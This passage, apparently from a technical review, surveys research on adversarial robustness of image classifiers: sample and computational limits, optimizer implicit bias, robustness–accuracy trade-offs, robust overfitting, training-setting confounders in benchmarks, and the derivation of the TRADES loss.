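Ding and colleagues then altered real datasets in ways that leave the pictures recognizable. They blurred the edges of MNIST digits to make them less binary, and pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 pictures toward 0 and 1 with

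$$\hat x = \tfrac12\,\text{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac12$$

where p = 2 changes nothing and larger values of p push harder. They trained and tested new networks on each version. Ordinary training reached similar clean accuracy on all of them, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. In a separate test with a certified training method, they proved robustness for 97.00% of test digits when every pixel was rounded to 0 or 1, against 62.30% on the original MNIST. Some of that difference may lie in the proofs, since certified accuracy is only a lower bound.

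A fixed ε probably explains part of the effect. With p = 4, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.28 and 0.72, so the difference between them more than doubles while the attacker's budget stays at 8/255. Ding and colleagues examined the distance between classes and several other possible explanations, but found none that was definitive. Whatever the cause, robust accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to robust accuracy on another with different lighting or contrast, even when the objects and labels are the same.

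### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if some classifier in a finite set F has error δ under attack, then a learner can find one with error at most δ + δ′ from a number of examples of order

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|F|$$

The learner measures every classifier in F by its error under attack on the training data and keeps the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of F, so F can be exponentially large without requiring too many examples. For the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, F needs about 2^d classifiers, so the number of examples needed is proportional to d.

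"Relatively few" examples can still be a lot. With d = 3,072 and δ = δ′ = 1%, the expression comes to about 426,000 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. That many examples are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the comparison doesn't show whether CIFAR-10 is large enough. The procedure would also have to compare about 10⁹²⁵ classifiers.

Whether a faster procedure always exists is the subject of their main theorem. They constructed a classification task with these properties:

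- A simple linear classifier learns it quickly if nobody attacks.
- A classifier that withstands large changes exists, and a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to identify it.
- No efficient algorithm based on statistical queries can learn a classifier that withstands even small changes.

A statistical query is a request for the average of some function over the data distribution, where the answer may be off by a small amount. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, relies on queries of this kind because it adjusts the parameters using averages of gradients. Logistic regression and support vector machines also rely on such queries.

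In the hard task, the inputs look like a standard Gaussian in every direction outside a randomly chosen subspace. Inside that subspace the two classes lie far apart, which makes robust classification possible, but many of their moments (the averages of powers and products of the features) match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm that queries averages over the data therefore learns almost nothing from each query about where the subspace is, and it needs exponentially many queries even if each answer is exponentially precise.

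The theorem covers only algorithms based on statistical queries, so other algorithms could in principle succeed. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), proves under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for a particular task, even though one exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes other tasks in which robust classification is possible but computationally inefficient.

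All of these tasks are artificial, and none of the proofs gives a reason to think that robust features are hidden in the same way in photographs. Adversarial training can fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but this doesn't show that robust learning is tractable, because a network could get the same fit by memorizing the images. The effect of adding data is better evidence. Robust accuracy should keep improving with more data if data are the bottleneck, but stay near chance if the computation is infeasible. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments it keeps rising, which favours a shortage of data as the explanation, at least at the dataset sizes they tested.

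### Many perfect fits, one choice

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Which fit it learns depends on the training algorithm, and researchers call an algorithm's tendency to favor certain fits its implicit bias. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how this bias affects the robustness of linear models.

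Two training points are enough to show the effect. Suppose (2, 1) is labeled +1, (−2, −1) is labeled −1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights grow in the ratio 2 to 1. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, so the second weight stays at zero. Sign gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so they stay equal. All three classifiers label both points correctly.

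The size of the change that each classifier tolerates is

$$\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|_*}$$

where the denominator is the dual norm, the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. Against an ℓ∞ attacker this is the sum of the absolute weights, against an ℓ2 attacker it is the length of the weight vector, and against an ℓ1 attacker, who has a limit on the sum of all changes, it is the largest absolute weight.

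| Algorithm | Weights (up to scale) | ℓ∞ tolerance | ℓ2 tolerance | ℓ1 tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each of three training algorithms is best against a different type of attack. Faghri and colleagues proved this for every linearly separable dataset under ordinary training with an exponential loss. Coordinate descent approaches the linear classifier with the greatest ℓ∞ tolerance on the training points, gradient descent the one with the greatest ℓ2 tolerance, and sign gradient descent the one with the greatest ℓ1 tolerance.

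The differences are small in two dimensions but can be large in many. Suppose that the positive example has one feature equal to 1 and 10,000 others equal to 0.1, and that the negative example has the same values with the signs reversed. Coordinate descent finds a classifier that uses only the large feature and tolerates an ℓ∞ change of 1, whereas gradient descent finds one that uses all the features and tolerates a change of only 0.10. In simulations by Faghri and colleagues, the gap between the algorithms also grew with the ratio of features to examples.

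Architecture has a similar influence. Faghri and colleagues showed that gradient descent gives a two-layer convolutional network without nonlinearities the greatest tolerance to changes whose Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the change) are all small. Such a network can only represent linear functions, like a plain linear model, but gradient descent selects a different linear function for it. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of the training points, so they don't establish robustness on new inputs.

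Adversarial training only partly removes the problem, even though it trains against the right attacker directly, as Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. In the limit of tiny steps, gradient descent on the worst-case loss approaches the weight vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that classify every training point correctly under attack. The attacker's norm determines which classifiers qualify, but the selection among them still depends on the algorithm's own norm.

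In the two-point example, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of ε = 0.5 leads gradient descent to weights in the ratio 3 to 1. These weights tolerate a change of 1.75, compared with 1.67 after ordinary training and the maximum possible 2. From ε = 1 upward, gradient descent drops the second feature and reaches 2. Tsilivis and colleagues found more generally that the algorithms' solutions converge as ε approaches the largest value the data allow, so the choice of algorithm matters most at intermediate values of ε.

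*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) brings the theory closer to practice by allowing larger steps. An earlier proof for gradient descent with finite steps required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. The newer analysis, which covers logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, also proves faster convergence to the same kind of solution.

In simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues with dense synthetic data, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well without attacks. With ℓ∞ attacks and few training examples, coordinate descent's robust generalization gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller. Gradient descent did about as well as coordinate descent when the researchers wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and trained u and v instead. The model can still represent the same functions, but keeping u and v short keeps the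 sum of absolute weights small, which limits how much an ℓ∞ attack can change the model's output.

However, matching the algorithm to the attacker is not always right. If the true rule uses many features but each input has only a few nonzero values, the bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues favour weights with a small ℓ2 norm, even under ℓ∞ attacks.

For neural networks, nobody can yet predict which algorithm suits which attack. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits, but sign gradient descent did 4.11 points better on test digits, averaged over three runs. In the two-point linear example, sign gradient descent was the worst of the three algorithms against ℓ∞ attacks. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.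 The network experiments, all on MNIST, show that the algorithm can affect robust test accuracy even when robust training accuracy is perfect.

### Correct examples that do harm

An algorithm's built-in bias toward certain solutions can also explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in which the true rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and the learning algorithm returns the shortest weight vector that fits its data.

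In their three-dimensional example, let the true weights be (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one input, (0, 0, 1), with the correct target 1, and the shortest fit is (0, 0, 1). Now add a second input, (1, 1, 0), also with its correct target of 1. The shortest fit becomes (½, ½, 1), because splitting the weight equally between two features makes the vector shorter than putting it all on one. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the second has a variance of 10 while the first has a variance of 1, the mean squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to

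$$1\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + 10\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = 2.75$$

The added example was correct, but it still made the predictions worse. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled inputs near the existing ones, so it can worsen predictions in the same way. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if all features have equal variance and no correlation, or if the examples cover every direction.

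The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe persists with unlimited data, while the finite-sample conflict disappears with enough examples. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more of the training images. This supports the finite-sample explanation, although the comparison stops at 50,000 images, where the difference was still above zero.

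They also proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. In this method, an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled inputs, and robust training then uses those labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method mostly eliminates the trade-off on a synthetic regression problem shaped like a staircase, where the ordinary model needs only a few labels to get the overall slope right.

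With very few examples, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for attacks that target the informative part of the input. In their model, the first feature is +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, the other d − 1 features are Gaussian noise, and the attacker can change only the first feature, by up to ε.

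Let d = 1,000, r = 12 and the noise variance be 1, with 50 training examples. In so many dimensions the 50 noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and a linear classifier can separate the training examples using noise alone, with a margin of about √(999/50) = 4.5. The true feature offers a margin of 6, so ordinary training gives it more weight than the noise. Adversarial training at ε = 4.5 reduces the margin of the true feature to 1.5, and most of the weight moves to the noise. On new examples, where the noise is useless, the error under the same attack follows from

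$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}\right)$$

up to random fluctuations. It is about 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on images. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, networks trained against an attacker who blacks out a 2 × 2 square had a higher error under that attack than networks trained normally. On photographs of land and water birds, with an attacker who brightens or darkens the bird, adversarial training hurt with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more. Both attacks remove information about the object, whereas small ℓ∞ changes to a photograph remove very little. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the usual ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training clearly raises robust accuracy, so the reversal seems most relevant to small datasets and visible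 changes.

### Smoothness and generalization in trained networks

Yang and colleagues proved that separated classes allow a robust classifier with a small local Lipschitz constant, then measured how far trained networks fall short of it. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and four other methods. Gradient regularization penalizes a steep loss around each training input, and locally linear regularization penalizes a curved one. Robust self-training, which they ran without the unlabelled data, adds the loss on clean inputs to λ times the loss on attacked ones. TRADES adds to the clean loss β times a penalty on how much an attack changes the output.

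For each network with output f, they estimated an empirical Lipschitz constant:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

This is the steepest change in output they could find around each test input, averaged over the test set. They searched for it with ten gradient steps, and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD. They used the four image datasets whose class gaps they had measured, plus the synthetic staircase problem. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, the results were as follows:

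| Training method | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Lipschitz measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 85.3% | 41.8% | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
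| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the most robust methods produce the smoothest networks and also generalize poorly. Adversarial training had a robust generalization gap of 49.9 points. TRADES with β = 6 was twice as smooth as adversarial training by their measure (13.1 against 26.2, where lower is smoother), and its robust accuracy was five points higher.

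Smoothness alone does not explain the ranking. In one comparison, gradient regularization gave nearly the same Lipschitz measure as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a Lipschitz measure of 2,145 and 79.9% robust accuracy, while gradient regularization had a measure of 887 and only 62.1%. The paper's theorem suggests a reason, since it requires both a small Lipschitz constant and a large gap between the score of the correct class and the others. The measure leaves out that gap. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten would divide the measure by ten without changing any prediction.

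Yang and colleagues changed the loss and observed both smoothness and robustness, so they cannot tell whether one caused the other. Smoothness and robustness are also related by construction, because both depend on how far the output moves within the same small neighbourhood, and TRADES penalizes that movement directly. The closest thing to a controlled test is raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 with everything else the same. On CIFAR-10, this halved the Lipschitz measure and raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points. On Restricted ImageNet, it cut the measure more than tenfold, but raised robust accuracy by only 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance.

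Ten-step PGD is a weak attack by current standards, so Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for adversarial training and from 48.6% to 46.1% for TRADES with β = 6, so their order did not change. Locally linear regularization fell from 22.1% to 14.6%, below gradient regularization, so the ranking of those two under PGD was wrong. Adversarial training still had a robust gap of 49.0 points, which is unlikely to be an artefact of the attack because a weak attack inflates training and test accuracy alike.

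A classifier can have a small robust gap without being robust. Ordinary training has a robust gap of zero on CIFAR-10 because the resulting classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, in both training and testing.

To test whether poor generalization limits robust accuracy, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and often reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% and shrank its robust gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points. The gain was almost the same under the stronger attack. On SVHN, dropout raised robust accuracy by about four to eight points for all three robust methods.

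The shrinking gap between training and test accuracy overstates the benefit. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, it narrowed by 16.2 points, but only 3.7 of these came from better test accuracy. The other 12.4 came from training accuracy falling from 91.2% to 78.8%. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed by 5.9 points while robust test accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. For robust self-training, it narrowed by 10.5 points while robust test accuracy fell from 41.8% to 40.2%. These last two networks also became less smooth.

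Reducing overfitting on CIFAR-10 helped only TRADES, not the other two methods, which suggests that overfitting was not the whole problem. The baselines may also have been unusually prone to overfitting, because Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training, could explain part of the gap. The dropout results cannot distinguish a shortage of data from an unsuitable implicit bias, because dropout changes which classifier training selects while the training pictures stay the same.

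## Experiments on training settings

Robust overfitting may be one reason for the large generalization gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, and it depends heavily on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the network over 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They started the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

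Shortly after the first drop, robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy went from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so it gave no sign of the problem. The same thing happened on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the full ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes):

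| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at its best epoch. With it, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent improvements on adversarial training.

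They had picked the best epoch using the test images, which gives an unfair advantage. To measure this advantage, they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and picked the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images instead. That epoch had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

They also tried other remedies on the ResNet-18 and tuned the strength of each. These included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

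| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute parameter values | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Weight decay | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only the extra images clearly raised the best accuracy. A paper that compares a new augmentation with a baseline at the final epoch could therefore report a gain of several points that mostly disappears when both methods use early stopping.

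### Changing one setting at a time

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found that their basic settings differed widely. Nine methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and the batch size, the number of images per update, ranged from 32 to 256.

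To measure how much such differences matter, they fixed a baseline: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with batches of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 110 epochs. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which also carries over part of the previous update. They kept the epoch with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. This gave 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack. For a larger network, WRN-34-10, the figures were 86.07%, 56.60% and 52.19%. They then changed one setting at a time, with these effects in percentage points:

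| Change | Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0002 | WRN-34-10 | +0.1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | WRN-34-10 | −0.2 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Adam optimizer | ResNet-18 | +0.7 | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| AdamW optimizer | ResNet-18 | −0.8 | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| Weaker attack early in training | ResNet-18 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
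| Running averages in batch normalization | ResNet-18 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Weight decay had one of the largest effects on robust accuracy and almost none on clean accuracy, so choosing it by clean accuracy could easily lead to a value that is bad for robustness. Robust overfitting began earlier with smaller values. Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epoch 40, before robust accuracy began to fall, but the networks with less weight decay were still less robust.

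Differences in weight decay complicate the early-stopping result. Rice's team used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the original TRADES code used 0.0002. With 0.0002 and early stopping, Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached only 52.1% under PGD, well below the 56.6% published for TRADES. The networks and attacks differ slightly between these experiments, but it seems that early stopping alone did not close the gap with TRADES and that the larger weight decay accounted for much of the improvement.

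Some methods depend on training settings more than others, so giving every method the same settings doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing them fairly. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy to ordinary adversarial training and 2.9 to TRADES, but only 1.1 to FastAT and 1.4 to FreeAT, two faster methods. The alternative is to tune each method separately, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does for 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, loss, fine-tuning procedure and dataset. The paper criticizes earlier benchmarks for using a single setting throughout.

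Settings also affect each other. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 on WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well brought it back to 55.49%, so most of the drop came from not adjusting the learning rate to the larger batch.

Batch normalization is a less obvious confounder. It rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance, which come from the current batch during training and from running averages during testing. When a training program generates attacks, it can use either. Across six architectures, using the running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. Clean accuracy could therefore differ by a point or more between two papers because of an unreported difference in this setting.

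Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the right label from 100% to, for example, 80% and spreads the rest over the other labels. Moderate smoothing helped slightly, but at a smoothing level of 0.4 the result depended on the attack. Under 1,000 steps of PGD with the usual loss, accuracy rose from 52.31% without smoothing to 52.96%. With a loss based on the difference between class scores, it fell from 50.55% to 50.44%. Smoothing at this level seems to have made the usual loss less useful to the attacker without making the network harder to fool.

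### Optimizers and their learning rates

The table shows a large drop with the optimizers Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size for each parameter separately. But Pang and colleagues ran both with only one initial learning rate, 0.0001. The 4.5-point drop with Adam applies to that rate, and a better rate might reduce it.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across directions in a layer's weight matrix. On WRN-34-10 with CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 46.71% with Muon, 2.6 points higher than with SGD (44.11%), and 42.47% with AdamW. However, the SGD baseline of Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with the same architecture and weight decay, 8 points higher than the SGD result in the Muon paper and 5 points higher than the Muon result.

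Muon's lead doesn't show that it would beat well-tuned SGD, because the learning rate may explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues started training their convolutional networks at a learning rate of 1.0, ten times the usual value. When Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18, starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 49.0%.

### A gain that a stronger attack removes

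Weakening the training attack appears to improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a version, from an earlier paper by another group, that stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the picture. If this happens at the third of ten steps, ordinary adversarial training continues to the tenth, but the weakened version trains on the picture from step three. Later in training, it allows one extra step after the first mistake, and then two.

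With these extra steps introduced at epochs 40 and 70, ResNet-18's clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set rose from 82.52% to 86.52%, while its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only slightly, from 53.58% to 52.65%. Accuracy fell more under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to 46.60%.

The gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results is wider when the second extra step comes at epoch 100. The network then classifies 404 more clean images correctly and only 36 fewer under PGD, but 247 fewer under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD would suggest a gain of four points in clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, whereas AutoAttack shows that this method, like others, trades robustness for clean accuracy.

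The difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies by network, so subtracting a fixed amount from every PGD result would not correct for it. The difference was 5.1 points for the ResNet-18 baseline and 7.2 for the weakened version with the later step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a single-step method has 51.31% accuracy under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of almost 9 points.

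### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses that average as the final network. With a decay rate of 0.9995, each update keeps 99.95% of the old average and adds 0.05% of the current parameters, so the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty adversarial training methods under the same rules, with three random seeds per method and no extra data. Most are fast methods that replace PGD with a single gradient step. For PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. AutoAttack accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100, from 21.4% to 26.9%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 17.0% to 19.8%.

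Averaging may help less than these figures suggest. Pan and Yao say that all methods use both averaging and label smoothing, but the plain PGD entry evidently omits averaging and possibly label smoothing too. Its 44.3% is also low. With the same architecture and weight decay but neither technique, the baseline of Pang and colleagues reached 48.5%, only two points below the averaged network. One difference is that Pan and Yao change the learning rate gradually, which Rice and colleagues found gave a lower best robust accuracy than a sudden drop. Some of the six-point gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore only make up for the schedule.

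A comparison can reverse depending on whether the baseline uses averaging. LIET, a single-step method from the same research group, reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging, which is 5.7 points above plain PGD training but half a point below PGD training with averaging. Its main advantage is speed, since it took about 43 minutes to train, against nearly two hours for PGD.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that averaged networks scored no better than chance until their batch-normalization statistics were recalculated on 4,096 training images. Someone who skipped this step could easily conclude that averaging ruins robust networks.

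### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

The drop in the learning rate can't fully explain the overfitting. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, robust accuracy began to fall before the first drop. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, and overfitting appeared with all of them. Network size doesn't explain it either, since robust accuracy declined at every width they tried, although wider networks reached a higher best accuracy.

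Memorization has more direct support. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) divides the training images into a learnable set and an "unlearnable" one, and proposes that the network fits the unlearnable set by memorizing noise. If so, the labels of those images should not matter. With those labels randomly shuffled, the network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the unlearnable images, and robust test accuracy rose and fell as before. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. This is good evidence that the correct labels in the unlearnable set contribute little to generalization. To show that the unlearnable images cause the decline in robust test accuracy, an experiment would also need to leave them out of training and find that the decline disappears.

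Overfitting also depends on the size of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows only mild overfitting on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and much more at 8/255. It lists earlier explanations based on label noise and on differences in loss between training examples, and adds one based on features that several classes share. These explanations may overlap with one based on memorization, because a larger ε could leave more images that the network can fit only by memorizing them.

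In *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023) argue that networks generalize better under attack when they lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss. They present weight averaging as one way to reach flatter regions and propose training with small random changes to the weights as another.

The optimizer comparison by Yan and colleagues fits this account. It includes sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before calculating each update, and so favours flat regions. With SGD, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 fell from 44.1% at the best epoch to 37.2% at the last, whereas with SAM it was 46.1% and 46.2%. SAM prevented the decline in this run, but this could be because it made memorization harder, and flatness may only be a side effect.

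### Larger datasets and repeated runs

Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, though robust overfitting, at least, also occurs on ImageNet. When Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with SGD against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell from 22.2% at the best epoch to 8.4% at the last. Muon reached 19.0% at its best epoch and AdamW 7.6%, but the three optimizers were not tuned equally, and the test used only 2,000 images. Some recent papers report both the best and the final epoch, which makes the decline visible. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, does this with the same weight decay and 110-epoch schedule as Pang and colleagues.

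Most of the comparisons that change one setting come from single runs, so it matters how much results vary with the random seed. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with five seeds in each of two setups, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 and 0.24 points. Pan and Yao found 0.08 points for plain PGD training and 0.15 with averaging. The effects of weight decay and the optimizer are far too large to be explained by this variation. The 0.7-point effect of label smoothing is probably real, but the changes in AutoAttack accuracy from batch-normalization mode could easily be chance.

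Single-step training is less predictable. Standard deviations over three seeds reach about 0.7 points in both *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels. Single-step training can also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under stronger attacks drops to nearly zero. In the benchmark of Pan and Yao, the ELLE method averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give these figures.

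Even among stable methods, the ranking can be mostly noise. Three of the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10, NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI, scored 50.1%, 50.0% and 49.9%, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, LIET and FGSM-PGI were again close, at 26.6% and 26.3%, but NuAT fell to 14.4%. Proofs of robustness can depend even more on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

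## Experiments and theory on the loss function

The TRADES training loss, which penalizes changes in the output under attack, comes from a bound on robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives the bound and tests the loss. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 56.61% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. In later experiments with matched settings, the loss accounted for at most about two percentage points of that difference.

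### From robust error to TRADES

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a network whose score f(x) gives the predicted label by its sign. An input can fail under attack in two ways. Either the network already gets it wrong, or the network gets it right but some allowed change carries it across the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore exactly the sum of a natural error and a boundary error:

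$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.70% of clean images and classified another 40.26% correctly but vulnerably, so its total error under attack was 52.96%. TRADES misclassified slightly more clean images (15.08%) but left far fewer correctly classified ones vulnerable (28.31%), for a total of 43.39%.

Gradient descent can't minimize either error directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss φ(α), which is smoother and is large when the margin α = y·f(x) is negative. One example is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0).

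Zhang and colleagues bounded the natural error with a classical result. The excess of the natural error over its lowest possible value, R\*_nat, is at most ψ⁻¹ applied to the excess of the average surrogate loss over its own minimum, R\*_φ. The function ψ depends on the surrogate loss φ. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

The boundary error needs a new step. If an attack can push x across the boundary, then for some allowed x′ the product f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative, and φ of that product is at least φ(0). With φ(0) ≥ 1, the worst-case value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 on every input that counts toward the boundary error, for any positive λ. It is never negative on the others, so its average is at least the boundary error. Together the two steps give

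$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

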